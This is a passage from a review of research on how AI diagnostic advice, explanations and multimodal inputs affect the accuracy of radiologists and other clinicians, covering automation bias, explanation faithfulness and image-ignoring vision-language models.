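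Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested a model that had worked well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of 21 hospital X-ray examinations of arms and hands. The 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers who took part each saw three examinations, first without AI, then with a heat map, and finally with the AI's yes-or-no diagnosis and its confidence. The confidence shown for one wrong answer was 99.3%.

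| Participants | AI right: accuracy before and after | AI wrong: accuracy before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 44.3% → 57.3% | 59.0% → 49.4% |
| Qualified radiographers | 50.5% → 65.2% | 68.6% → 64.3% |

Students and qualified staff both gained more from right advice than they lost from wrong advice. Overall, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 60.6%, slightly above the AI's own 57.1%. Participants were initially more accurate on the examinations that the AI got wrong than on those it got right, so there was room for each to correct the other's errors. Students said the AI's diagnosis changed their minds in about a third of cases, compared with a fifth for qualified staff, but the differences in accuracy between the two groups were not statistically significant. Self-reported trust fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale in both groups, so participants seem to have noticed that the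 AI was poor. Rainey and colleagues collected the answers in 2021, and many participants viewed the X-rays on phones.

Wrong AI estimates can also worsen trainees' management decisions. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, without images. Each came with an "AI estimated malignancy risk" that was either sensible or wrong by at least 33 percentage points. Residents in the first three years of training chose the right management plan in 77.3% of cases with sensible estimates and 45.3% with wrong ones. The accuracy of their BI-RADS categories likewise fell from 57.3% to 38.7% with wrong estimates. Residents in their last two years hardly changed on either measure.

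Dusunceli Atman and colleagues suggest that wrong estimates can distort a trainee's decision even when the trainee has understood the lesion. Their figures only partly support this, because junior residents also chose the right category less often when the estimates were wrong. The cancer cases offer somewhat better support. With a sensible estimate, junior residents chose the right plan in 92% of these cases but the right category in 44%, so many of them were probably taking the plan from the AI. With a falsely low estimate, they chose the right plan in 48%. Each percentage comes from 25 answers. No resident worked without an estimate, so it is unclear how well they would have done alone.

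### Good advice that radiologists discount

The largest of these experiments found that radiologists relied too little on AI. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 patients. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probability for each finding and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. They used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answer, rather than a definitive test.

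On its own, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Showing them the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's predictions did influence the radiologists, closing 18% of the average gap between their estimates and the AI's. Only 16% of the radiologists called the AI inaccurate in the closing survey.

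To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compare the radiologists with someone who combines evidence perfectly. Their model is roughly

log odds with AI = b × (log strength of the AI's evidence) + d × (log odds alone)

where a perfect reasoner has b and d both equal to 1. Automation bias means that b is larger than d, and the opposite mistake, which they call automation neglect, means that b is smaller. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI then gives a score that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. If this is entirely new evidence, the odds should become 4 to 4, a 50% chance. A radiologist who gives the AI half weight (b = 0.5) multiplies the odds by only 2, the square root of 4, and ends up at 33%.

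This kind of discounting wastes information but can't make a decision worse, because the radiologist still moves in the right direction but stops short. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists also made a mistake that can do harm. They treated the AI's score as independent of their own judgment, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose the score mostly reflects the same faint shadow that made the radiologist suspicious. It might then justify multiplying the odds by only 1.5, which gives a probability of 27%. The radiologist who reached 33% by giving the AI half weight has therefore moved too far.

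The two mistakes together can explain why the average effect was close to zero. AI helped radiologists when it was confident that a finding was absent, but made them worse when it gave an intermediate probability. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were confident that nothing was wrong. When a radiologist has correctly ruled out a finding, a 40% probability from the AI mostly gives them a reason to doubt their judgment. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone.

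The AI in this experiment was a 2019 model that used only the image and gave probabilities without marking anything, so the lack of benefit may not carry over to current products. The underlying mistakes don't depend on the software's age, though. Radiologists may also have discounted AI findings outside the laboratory, in Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study. According to DOTmed, they recalled 4.6% of women whose mammograms had been flagged only by the AI, compared with 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports the researchers' concern that radiologists agreed too little with correct AI flags and too much with wrong ones.

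The effect of AI also varies widely between readers, which averages don't show. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed 140 radiologists from the same project across 15 chest X-ray findings. Without AI, the radiologists' probability estimates were off by between 6 and 14 points out of 100. With AI, the largest improvement for any radiologist was 1.4 points and the largest decline was 1.3. Years of practice, specialising in chest imaging and experience with AI tools did not predict who would improve.

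Contrary to a common assumption, the radiologists who performed worst without AI did not reliably gain more from it. Researchers can wrongly conclude otherwise if they use the same cases to measure both skill and benefit. A radiologist who has an unlucky day without AI will look weak and will probably do better next time with or without it, but the researchers will credit AI with the improvement. When Yu and colleagues deliberately used the same cases for both measurements, they found a strong link between weakness and benefit. The link disappeared when they measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another.

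### What experience protects against

Experience protected readers in the experiments with wrong advice but predicted nothing in the largest analysis. These results can both hold because Yu and colleagues measured the combined effect of right and wrong advice. A beginner can lose more than an expert from wrong advice and gain more from right advice, leaving the net effect about the same for both. The residents in the aneurysm experiment roughly fit this pattern, as they found every aneurysm but also believed more of the false alarms. The samples also differed. Yu and colleagues studied practising radiologists with a median of six years' experience, so their result is weak evidence about first-year residents.

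Experience also seems to protect better against false alarms than against misses. A neuroradiologist can recognise a harmless vessel loop that software has marked, but has to find a cancer the software missed without any prompt. The readers studied by Taib and colleagues had a median of 14 years' experience and handled false alarms well, but they missed many more of the cancers that the software missed. The senior residents who resisted falsely low risk estimates are only weak evidence against this pattern, because they worked from written descriptions in which somebody had already found the lesion. In the Milan experiment, the most experienced radiologists still followed wrong advice in 30% of cases when it came first, against 41.7% for the least experienced, but the difference means little with two radiologists in each group.

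### Missed disease and false alarms

Taib and colleagues' results suggest that false-negative advice does far more harm than false-positive advice. Yu and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Radiologists' estimates often improved when the AI's probability was too low and got worse when it was too high.

However, Taib and colleagues counted cancers that readers missed, while Yu and colleagues measured how far each probability estimate was from the experts' average, mostly for findings that were absent or doubtful. Suppose the experts put the chance of a finding at 30%, the AI says 10%, and a radiologist alone would have said 50%. If the AI draws the radiologist down to 40%, its error has improved the radiologist's estimate. An AI that estimates too low can therefore help a radiologist who estimates too high, but this doesn't make a missed cancer harmless. Yu and colleagues also warn against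 inferring a mechanism from the pattern.

For a single patient with cancer, false reassurance is probably the more dangerous error, and this is more likely to be true the better the reader is. For a whole screening programme, which error does more harm depends on how often each occurs. In the earlier example of 10,000 women screened, the AI marked 54 cancers, missed six and raised 497 false alarms. If readers' sensitivity for the six missed cancers fell by 32 percentage points, as it did in the eye-tracking experiment, readers would miss about two more cancers. The AI would offset that loss if its marks helped readers find two cancers, among the other 54, that they would otherwise have overlooked. If one false alarm in ten persuaded a reader to recall a healthy woman, about 50 women would have tests they did not need.

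## Experiments on explanations

In most of these experiments, readers saw a category, a mark or a probability, with little explanation of why the AI had produced it. Developers hope that adding explanations will help clinicians tell right advice from wrong. But explanations might make all advice more convincing, leading clinicians to follow more of both the right and the wrong advice.

### How software explains an answer

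A heatmap shows which parts of an image most affected the AI's answer. The usual method, Grad-CAM, runs after the model has produced an answer such as pneumonia. The model contains feature maps, which are grids that each record where a particular pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM weights each map by how strongly it affects the pneumonia score, adds the maps together, and overlays the total on the X-ray as colour. The heatmap shows where the influence came from but not what the model detected there. Colour over the base of a lung could come from fluid, a rib or a tube. A box gives even less detail because it only marks a region.

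Other software shows example cases. It converts the new image into a list of numbers, searches a library for images with similar numbers and displays the closest. In the version that Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, every example had the same diagnosis as the AI's answer, so users never saw a look-alike with a different diagnosis. That would be the most useful comparison when the AI is wrong.

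Language models explain their answers in words, and the instruction determines the format. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 the same cases with three different instructions. One patient was a 59-year-old woman with uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye. Her right eye was painful and blind, and she had a mass in the eye socket and masses in the liver.

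- When the instruction was just to diagnose the patient, the model wrote a short text that ended in metastatic cancer, probably from the eye.
- When it was to list and explain diagnoses, the model ranked five, from metastatic carcinoma down to sarcoidosis, with a few lines on each. Melanoma was not among them.
- When it was to explain step by step, the model named metastatic melanoma of the eye and gave six supporting points.

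One of the six points had the heading "Pathological Confirmation", but the case description included no tissue results. It included only the fact that surgeons had removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue.

A model that had no part in the diagnosis can also write the explanation. In the skin experiment, an image classifier chose the diagnosis and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for it. When the classifier misclassified a harmless mole as a melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole's irregularities as signs of cancer.

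### The argument over explainable AI

The main argument for explanations is that the reader can check them. A radiologist told that there is a nodule in the right upper lung can look there and reject the advice if the "nodule" is two blood vessels crossing. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) presents a model that writes out its reasoning in the order a radiologist might follow. Its developers report that the full reasoning helped expert radiologists audit errors, made them more confident and reduced the time they took to finalise reports.

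The main argument against explanations is that they persuade people whether or not they are right. Xu and colleagues point out that readers have to work to interpret a heatmap, whereas a written rationale gives them the interpretation. A phrase such as "irregular border" can also change what the reader sees in an ambiguous image. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that dermatologists trusted an AI more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when it explained its answers. These increases are weak evidence in favour of explanations, because extra trust is good for patients only if it goes to the right answers.

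Some critics want to abandon explainable AI altogether. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trace the field's growth to 2016, when the US defence research agency DARPA began funding it and the EU adopted data protection rules that they describe as including a right to explanation. They argue that if an explanation matched everything a model computes, it would be the model in an understandable form, and there would be no black box left to explain. An after-the-fact explanation of a black box must therefore, in their view, differ from what the model does, and users can't tell by how much. They would rather have experts test a system's predictions against real outcomes, so that people can rely on its record without understanding how it works.

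This is a good argument against treating a heatmap or a rationale as a full account of the model. It is weaker when a radiologist uses an explanation to locate something on the scan, because the explanation can help with that even if the model reached its answer another way. A model's good track record also doesn't settle when clinicians should rely on it, because the record doesn't show which answers are wrong.

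### Heatmaps, boxes and similar cases

If explanations let clinicians catch errors, they should help most when a model is badly flawed. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with deliberately biased models. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 572 clinicians in 13 US states judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw each patient's symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time.

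A standard model's predictions raised clinicians' accuracy to 75.9%, and adding image-based explanations raised it to 77.4%. A biased model's predictions lowered accuracy to 61.7%, or 63.9% with explanations. The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the bias, but this difference could be due to chance. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI could be biased by patients' demographic characteristics, so many may not have realised that an odd explanation could be a sign of bias. Clinicians who had learned to look for such flaws might have done better.

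A 2024 experiment by Drew Prinster and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation. According to Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. Some saw a local explanation (a box around the suspicious area), and others saw a global one (similar images from earlier cases).

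| | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local (box) | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Global (similar cases) | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Compared with similar cases, boxes raised physicians' accuracy by 7.5 percentage points when the AI's advice was right and lowered it by 2.5 points when the advice was wrong. If these figures held in practice, boxes would give better overall accuracy with any AI that is right more than a quarter of the time. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, physicians would score about 79% with boxes and 73% with similar cases. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious.

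The kind of explanation mattered much less than whether the advice was right. Physicians did very badly with wrong advice whichever explanation they saw, so neither was a good safeguard. Some of the gap between right and wrong advice may be due to harder cases, since these figures include no readings without AI for comparison. Physicians also agreed or disagreed with the AI faster when they saw a box, whether or not the advice was right. A box could save them time by showing them where to check, but it could also lead them to check less.

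### A bare prediction against a written rationale

Xu and colleagues asked 153 primary care physicians to name skin diseases from photographs, and compared the effects of a bare AI prediction, a heatmap, similar images and a written explanation. Working alone, the physicians gave the right disease as their first answer in 11.5% of cases. AI raised this by 25.8 percentage points when it gave only a prediction and a confidence level, and by 17.7 points when it added a written explanation.

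*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) reports that clinicians did best with no explanation. That group had the highest average, but its 8-point lead over the group given written explanations could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 21 points worse with written explanations to 4 points better. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that written explanations helped these doctors diagnose, and only weak evidence that they hurt.

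Wrong predictions barely changed the doctors' accuracy with any kind of explanation, which Xu and colleagues interpret as resilience. However, doctors who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose, and a doctor who switched from one wrong diagnosis to another would also have counted as unaffected. Low accuracy is also a problem for their measure of deference, which classed participants as deferential if they misdiagnosed every case the AI got wrong. Each doctor saw only two or three such cases, so a doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would still have had about a three-in-four chance of counting as deferential.

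The results for the general public are easier to interpret. The 623 lay participants, who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles, were right 69.7% of the time alone, so their accuracy had room to fall. When the AI gave only a prediction, correct advice raised their accuracy by 8.6 points and wrong advice lowered it by 14.6. When it added a written explanation, the gain was 13.4 points and the loss was 21.1. The explanation made both correct and wrong advice more persuasive to them. Medical students, who did the same task as the doctors, also relied on the AI more than the doctors did.

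### Step-by-step reasoning and ranked lists

Spitzer and colleagues report the strongest result in favour of explanations. They recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience and gave each 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis, making 2,020 assessments in all. A control group of 24 worked without AI. The other 77 saw GPT-4's advice, including its errors, in one of the three formats.

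| | Bare diagnosis | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| AI's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first answer) | 80% |
| Gain over no AI, in points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Followed right diagnoses | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed wrong diagnoses | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges cover both cases with correct explanations and cases with incorrect ones. Only the 12.2-point gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The step-by-step group was also more accurate than the group shown only a diagnosis, by 7.2 points, and the group shown a ranked list, by 9.7 points. GPT-4 alone was still more accurate than any group of radiologists, so no format produced complementarity.

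Radiologists followed about 30% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, both in the group shown step-by-step reasoning and in the group shown only a diagnosis. This comparison doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that visible reasoning helped radiologists recognise and correct the AI's errors. Nor does it support the claim by LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where several of the researchers work, that short answers can foster misplaced confidence.

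The step-by-step group also received more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, 15 when it gave only a diagnosis and 13 when it ranked a list. One extra right answer in 20 could account for at most 5 points of the step-by-step group's 7.2-point advantage over the diagnosis-only group. Chance may explain the rest, since the confidence interval for that advantage starts at 0.3 points. But the advantage persisted in a statistical model that adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right.

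Spitzer and colleagues also ran an analysis limited to cases in which the diagnosis and the explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In these cases, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. Accuracy was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with a bare diagnosis, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with a ranked list. Radiologists who saw a ranked list followed most of its wrong diagnoses, so their 95.8% accuracy suggests that the AI was right in nearly all these cases. The analysis therefore tests only part of the paper's conclusion. It suggests that the format matters little when the AI is right, but it doesn't show whether step-by-step reasoning helps when the AI is wrong.

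When the step-by-step diagnosis was right, the radiologists followed it in 90.8% of cases with a correct explanation and 94.0% with an incorrect one. This also counts against the idea that they were checking the reasoning, because testing each step should have made them more hesitant about a faulty explanation. Spitzer and colleagues observe that errors in the explanation had little effect on adherence. In the eye case, the steps mostly repeated findings already in the written description, so there was little for a radiologist to verify on the scan.

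The high adherence to wrong ranked lists is more striking. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make a list look complete, so doctors stop considering others. This can't fully explain the adherence, because in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second on the list. The seven cases may also have been harder to diagnose. GPT-4 got at least two of them right when it gave a bare diagnosis, so the groups did not see the same errors. A fairer test would show every group the same wrong diagnosis and change only the explanation.

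The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that radiologists did better with the step-by-step package, which combined better advice with longer reasoning, but much weaker evidence that the reasoning itself protected them from errors. The radiologists rated the AI about equally helpful in every format.

### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

In an experiment published in August 2026, Jiyoung Song and colleagues studied how the quality of a rationale affects readers. Ten readers evaluated 100 chest imaging cases with help from a language model, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. In one arrangement, GPT-5 received clinical data and a radiologist's written description of the images, and was right in 76% of cases. In the other, GPT-4o received the same clinical data and the images themselves, and was right in 27%, which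 gave the researchers many wrong suggestions to study.

Better rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept wrong ones (1.71). Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (0.54). These ratios multiply the odds rather than the percentage, so if a reader would otherwise accept a wrong suggestion 30% of the time, a ratio of 1.71 raises this to 42% and 0.54 lowers it to 19%.

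In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a lump in her chest wall. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, a rare cancer, and described a mass that crossed from the lining of the lung into the muscles between the ribs and took up contrast dye strongly but unevenly. This explanation scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. The woman actually had a solitary fibrous tumour of the lung's lining. In another case, three of five readers had the wrong diagnosis at first, but all five gave the right one after the model suggested mucormycosis, a fungal infection, and linked it to a ring-shaped pattern on the CT scans.

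The odds ratio of 1.71 may partly reflect differences between the cases, because Song and colleagues did not write both a good and a bad rationale for the same wrong diagnosis. A model can generate a better argument for a wrong diagnosis that closely resembles the right one, and readers would be more likely to accept such a diagnosis even without an argument. This weakens the claim that polished writing misled the readers, but using these explanations is still a concern, because readers most need help catching wrong diagnoses that are close to the right one.

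Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists followed wrong diagnoses equally often whether the AI gave long reasoning or only a diagnosis, while Song and colleagues found that better reasoning was associated with more acceptance of errors. These results are compatible because length alone may not persuade a radiologist, but a rationale that fits the image well may, even when the diagnosis is wrong.

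### Whether the stated reasoning produced the answer

An explanation is faithful if it describes what led the model to its answer, and it can be true without being faithful. Suppose a model has learned that patients with a chest drain usually have a pneumothorax. It detects a drain, reports a pneumothorax and writes that the edge of the collapsed lung is visible. The radiologist finds the edge, so the explanation is true, but the model relied on the drain. The radiologist now overestimates how well the model will do with the next patient, who has a pneumothorax and no drain.

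Researchers can't observe a model's reasons directly, so they change something and see whether the answer changes. The simplest way is to delete a step of the written reasoning. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that when Afolabi and colleagues did this with medical exam-style questions, deleting a single step changed the answer only about 10% of the time, and deletions improved answers about as often as they harmed them. Most steps therefore seem to have been unnecessary, although a model could have relied on several steps that supported the same conclusion, so that deleting one had little effect.

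In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) changed one clinical detail in a model's own reasoning, such as "left" to "right" or "present" to "absent", and checked whether the model switched to the answer that the edited text implied. They tested LLaVA-Med and MedGemma on questions about chest X-rays and scans of the head and abdomen. When they inserted the edited text as if the model had just written it, LLaVA-Med switched in 73.5% of the relevant cases and MedGemma in 61.6%. When they presented the same text as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med switched in 33.3% and MedGemma in 55.9%.

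The models' answers therefore often depended on their stated reasoning. However, the models followed false text even though the image had not changed, so one wrong step could lead to an answer that the image did not support. Changing the side (left or right) in the reasoning had the least effect in both models, so a radiologist who found the correct side there could not assume that the answer used it.

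Neither experiment shows whether the reasoning came from the image. *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested this by blacking out the part of a chest X-ray that contained the relevant finding and checking whether models still reported it. MedGemma 1.5 did so in 47.4% of all cases and 75% of pneumothorax cases. Some of these reports could be legitimate, because a large pneumothorax can displace the heart, and a black patch over the lung doesn't hide that. This is unlikely to explain the whole rate, since other models did far better on the same test.

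Radiologists had not spotted the problem by reading MedGemma's explanations. In a separate part of the project, three of them rated written reasoning without knowing its source. They gave MedGemma 4.34 out of 5 for placing findings correctly, higher than GPT 5.2 (3.79) or Claude Opus 4.5 (3.50). An explanation can therefore describe the right place on an ordinary image even if the model would have reported the same finding with that place hidden.

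Training can reduce how often models report hidden findings. Sharma and colleagues recorded 501 radiologists explaining their reasoning aloud while tracing the areas they were looking at. A model trained on both the reasoning and the traces reported hidden findings in only 4% of cases, compared with 19.6% for the original model. But every model they tested, including the newly trained one, still described abnormalities when asked for an interpretation without being given an image.

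The same project casts some doubt on heatmaps. Grad-CAM maps from the newly trained model had almost no correlation with where radiologists looked, even though hiding the relevant region nearly always changed the model's answer. Perhaps the model uses many other regions as well as the right one, or the heatmap doesn't accurately show what it uses. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, prefer to change the image and see whether the answer changes, which directly tests whether the answer depends on the image.

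A model's explanation can agree with its answer when both are wrong. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) asked four small, openly available models to assign BI-RADS categories to mammograms and explain their choices. In 56% to 92% of cases, depending on the model, the answer and the explanation were both wrong. One model correctly chose category 0, which means that the patient needs more imaging, but explained that the breast looked normal. Another gave the same explanation and chose category 1, normal, which was more consistent with the explanation but wrong.

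Some designs make part of the explanation faithful by construction. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) describes a model that first estimates the probability of each visible finding and then calculates the diagnosis from those findings. Radiologists specified which diseases can cause which findings. When a patient has several diseases, the model combines their effects with a formula called noisy-OR, which in its simplest form is

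chance of the finding = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

where each p is the chance that one disease would produce the finding by itself. If pneumonia causes a white patch 70% of the time and heart failure causes one 30% of the time, a patient with both has a 1 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 79% chance of showing it. The model then works backwards from the findings to the most likely diseases. The listed findings really do determine the diagnosis, so a radiologist who rejects one can see which conclusions should change. But an ordinary neural network still estimates the findings, and it could report fluid because it has detected a tube.

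### When a reader can check an explanation against the image

A reader can check a statement that names something visible in a particular place. If the AI reports that fluid has blunted the angle at the base of the right lung, a radiologist can look at that angle and compare it with the left. Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *S-Chain* to train models to give this kind of explanation. It contains 12,000 medical images in which experts linked each reasoning step to a marked region. A heatmap is harder to check. It can reveal that a model responded to a label in the corner of the film, but a heatmap that highlights the right area doesn't show that the model recognised the disease. A reader can't check a probability or a phrase such as "most likely" by looking at the image, because neither refers to anything visible in it.

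Checking the image also tests only part of a diagnosis. A reader could have confirmed that the woman's chest wall tumour crossed into the muscle and took up dye unevenly, but recognising that it wasn't a sarcoma required knowing what else looks like that. This may be why expertise protected readers in Song and colleagues' experiment. Some evidence also comes from outside the image. If a model diagnoses pneumonia partly because the notes mention fever, the radiologist has to check the notes too, which is easier if the software shows separately what each input suggests.

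Explanations are least useful when the AI misses something, because there is no box or description to examine. A radiologist has to search the whole mammogram to check "no suspicious mass". Better explanations would therefore be unlikely to prevent many of the missed cancers in the eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues.

An explanation's faithfulness to how the model reached its answer matters most when the clinician can't verify that answer. If a radiologist can see fluid on a scan and knows what it means, it makes little difference to that patient whether the model used something else to reach its answer. But when a model predicts heart disease from a chest scan, an unfaithful explanation could make the prediction seem to depend on visible calcium in the arteries when it came from something the radiologist would have dismissed.

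## Tests of models that combine images with other inputs

Multimodal AI combines an image with other data, such as a clinical note, laboratory results or an earlier report. Its diagnosis may depend mostly on the image, mostly on the text or on both, and the answer on the screen looks the same in every case. A radiologist who doubts a diagnosis based only on a chest scan can go back to the scan, but a radiologist who doubts a multimodal diagnosis can't tell from the answer which input to recheck.

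### How a model merges its inputs

*Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) describes a typical request. Researchers asked MedGemma-4B, a small open medical model, to write the findings section of a chest X-ray report. They gave it the front view of the chest and, where available, the parts of the original report that cover why the doctor ordered the X-ray, how the radiographer took it and which earlier images exist. A vision-language model usually handles such a request in five steps:

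1. An image encoder divides the X-ray into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers.
2. A connecting layer converts these lists into the format that the model uses for words.
3. The software puts the converted squares and the words into one sequence. Laboratory results usually go in as text, such as "white cells 16.2", although some models process them with a separate small network first.
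4. The model passes the sequence through dozens of layers. Each layer updates the numbers for a word by mixing in information from the squares and from other words, with weights that depend on the model's training.
5. The model calculates a probability for every possible next word, adds one word to its answer and repeats.

Nothing in these steps forces the model to favour the image. The model also never makes separate diagnoses from the X-ray and the note and then chooses between them. Mishra and colleagues explain that anyone who wants an answer based on each input alone has to ask for it separately, for example by running the model again without the note.

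A radiologist could not tell from the finished text of the findings which inputs the model had. In the same tests, MedGemma-4B received only the front view because its developers had designed it for single images, while MAIRA-2 also received the side view when there was one.

Mishra and colleagues add that networks trained on several inputs often rely on whichever input is easiest to learn from, and can do worse than a network trained on the best input alone. A network can learn that the words "heart failure" in a note tend to go with "heart failure" in the report much more easily than it can learn what fluid in the lungs looks like.

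### Removing, swapping and hiding the image

The simplest way to check whether a model uses the image is to remove it. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) reports that one chest X-ray model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time.

Models can answer some tests mostly without the image. For *MIRAGE* (2026), researchers trained a small text-only model on a large set of chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On new questions from the same set, it beat every leading multi-input model they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. NDTV reports that the researchers removed 74% to 77% of benchmark questions because a model could answer them without the image. The text-only model had practised on questions with the same patterns, so its result is better evidence against the benchmarks than against the models. A high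 score on such a test is therefore poor evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

A test that removes the image can also measure the wrong thing. Lotfinia and colleagues asked eight open systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. When they replaced the X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the multi-input models that normally used the image answered "no" to every question about a finding, if they answered at all. Their remaining accuracy depended on how often "no" was the correct answer.

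Their main test therefore swapped in another patient's X-ray and kept the question the same. A correct answer should stay the same if both patients have the finding the question asks about or both lack it, and should change if only one has it. A perfect model would change 0% of its correct answers in the first case and 100% in the second.

| Model | Correct answers changed: same label | Correct answers changed: opposite label |
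| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

The first three models clearly used the image, but they kept about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray made those answers wrong. Mistral's answers changed about as often whether or not they should have. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question, which would have earned it 100% on the questions where the finding was always present.

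Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed only 17.5% to 33.5% of the correct answers from the three models that used the image. Hiding the region had a similar effect on two radiologists who read 100 such X-rays, changing 38.4% of one's correct answers and 13.3% of the other's. Signs of disease often extend beyond the marked box, and many of the boxes were poorly placed, so swapping the X-ray is a better test of whether a model uses it. The radiologists were still more accurate overall, at 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, compared with 50% to 73% for the AI systems.

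Average accuracy can also hide complete failure on one disease. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that two of the models tested, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-7B, detected none of 432 pneumothorax cases. HuatuoGPT-7B's output for one of these X-rays described the lungs as well expanded, with no visible air outside them.

### When the text contradicts the image

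The text in the swapping test was only a question, but in hospital software it may include a history that points to a diagnosis. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the text and the image conflict. They used 1,000 cases, half normal and half with one of five chest abnormalities, and asked eight models whether each case was abnormal. They then paired X-rays with text from patients who had the opposite label.

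| What the model received | GPT-5 accuracy | Gemini 3 Pro accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X-ray and matching text | 83% | 83% |
| Text only | 83% | 83% |
| X-ray only | 67% | 68% |
| X-ray with contradictory text | 18% | 17% |

A model that never used the X-ray when it had text would get almost exactly these scores. If the text alone leads to the right answer 83% of the time, text from a patient with the opposite label should lead to it about 17% of the time. When the researchers instead kept the text and swapped the X-ray, both models still gave the answer that fitted the text 82% of the time. Telling the models to prioritise the image made no meaningful difference.

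How worrying this is depends on what the text contained. Restrepo and colleagues call it clinical history in some places and a radiology report in others. A report contains a radiologist's interpretation of the image, which would often deserve more weight than the model's own. Similarly, in the experiment AuntMinnie describes, the more accurate set-up used radiologists' descriptions instead of images. Giving this much weight to a history alone is much harder to defend. In either case, the models gave no protection against text filed under the wrong patient's name.

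The two sets of tests are reasonably consistent. Some models use the image when the text offers few clues, and largely stop using it when the text contains an answer. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model tested with only an image and a question will still use the image when the software also supplies the patient's record.

Restrepo and colleagues also added up to five earlier reports that they considered irrelevant, such as a knee X-ray or a brain MRI. With all five, LLaVA 1.5 fell from 79% to 66% and MedGemma 1.5 from 85% to 71%, but GPT-5 fell only from 86% to 84% and Gemini 3 Pro from 86% to 85%. One of the five was an earlier chest X-ray report that contradicted the current image, which a clinician would probably consider relevant. Even so, old records affected the larger models much less than text about the current case did.

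### Answers that follow the typical patient

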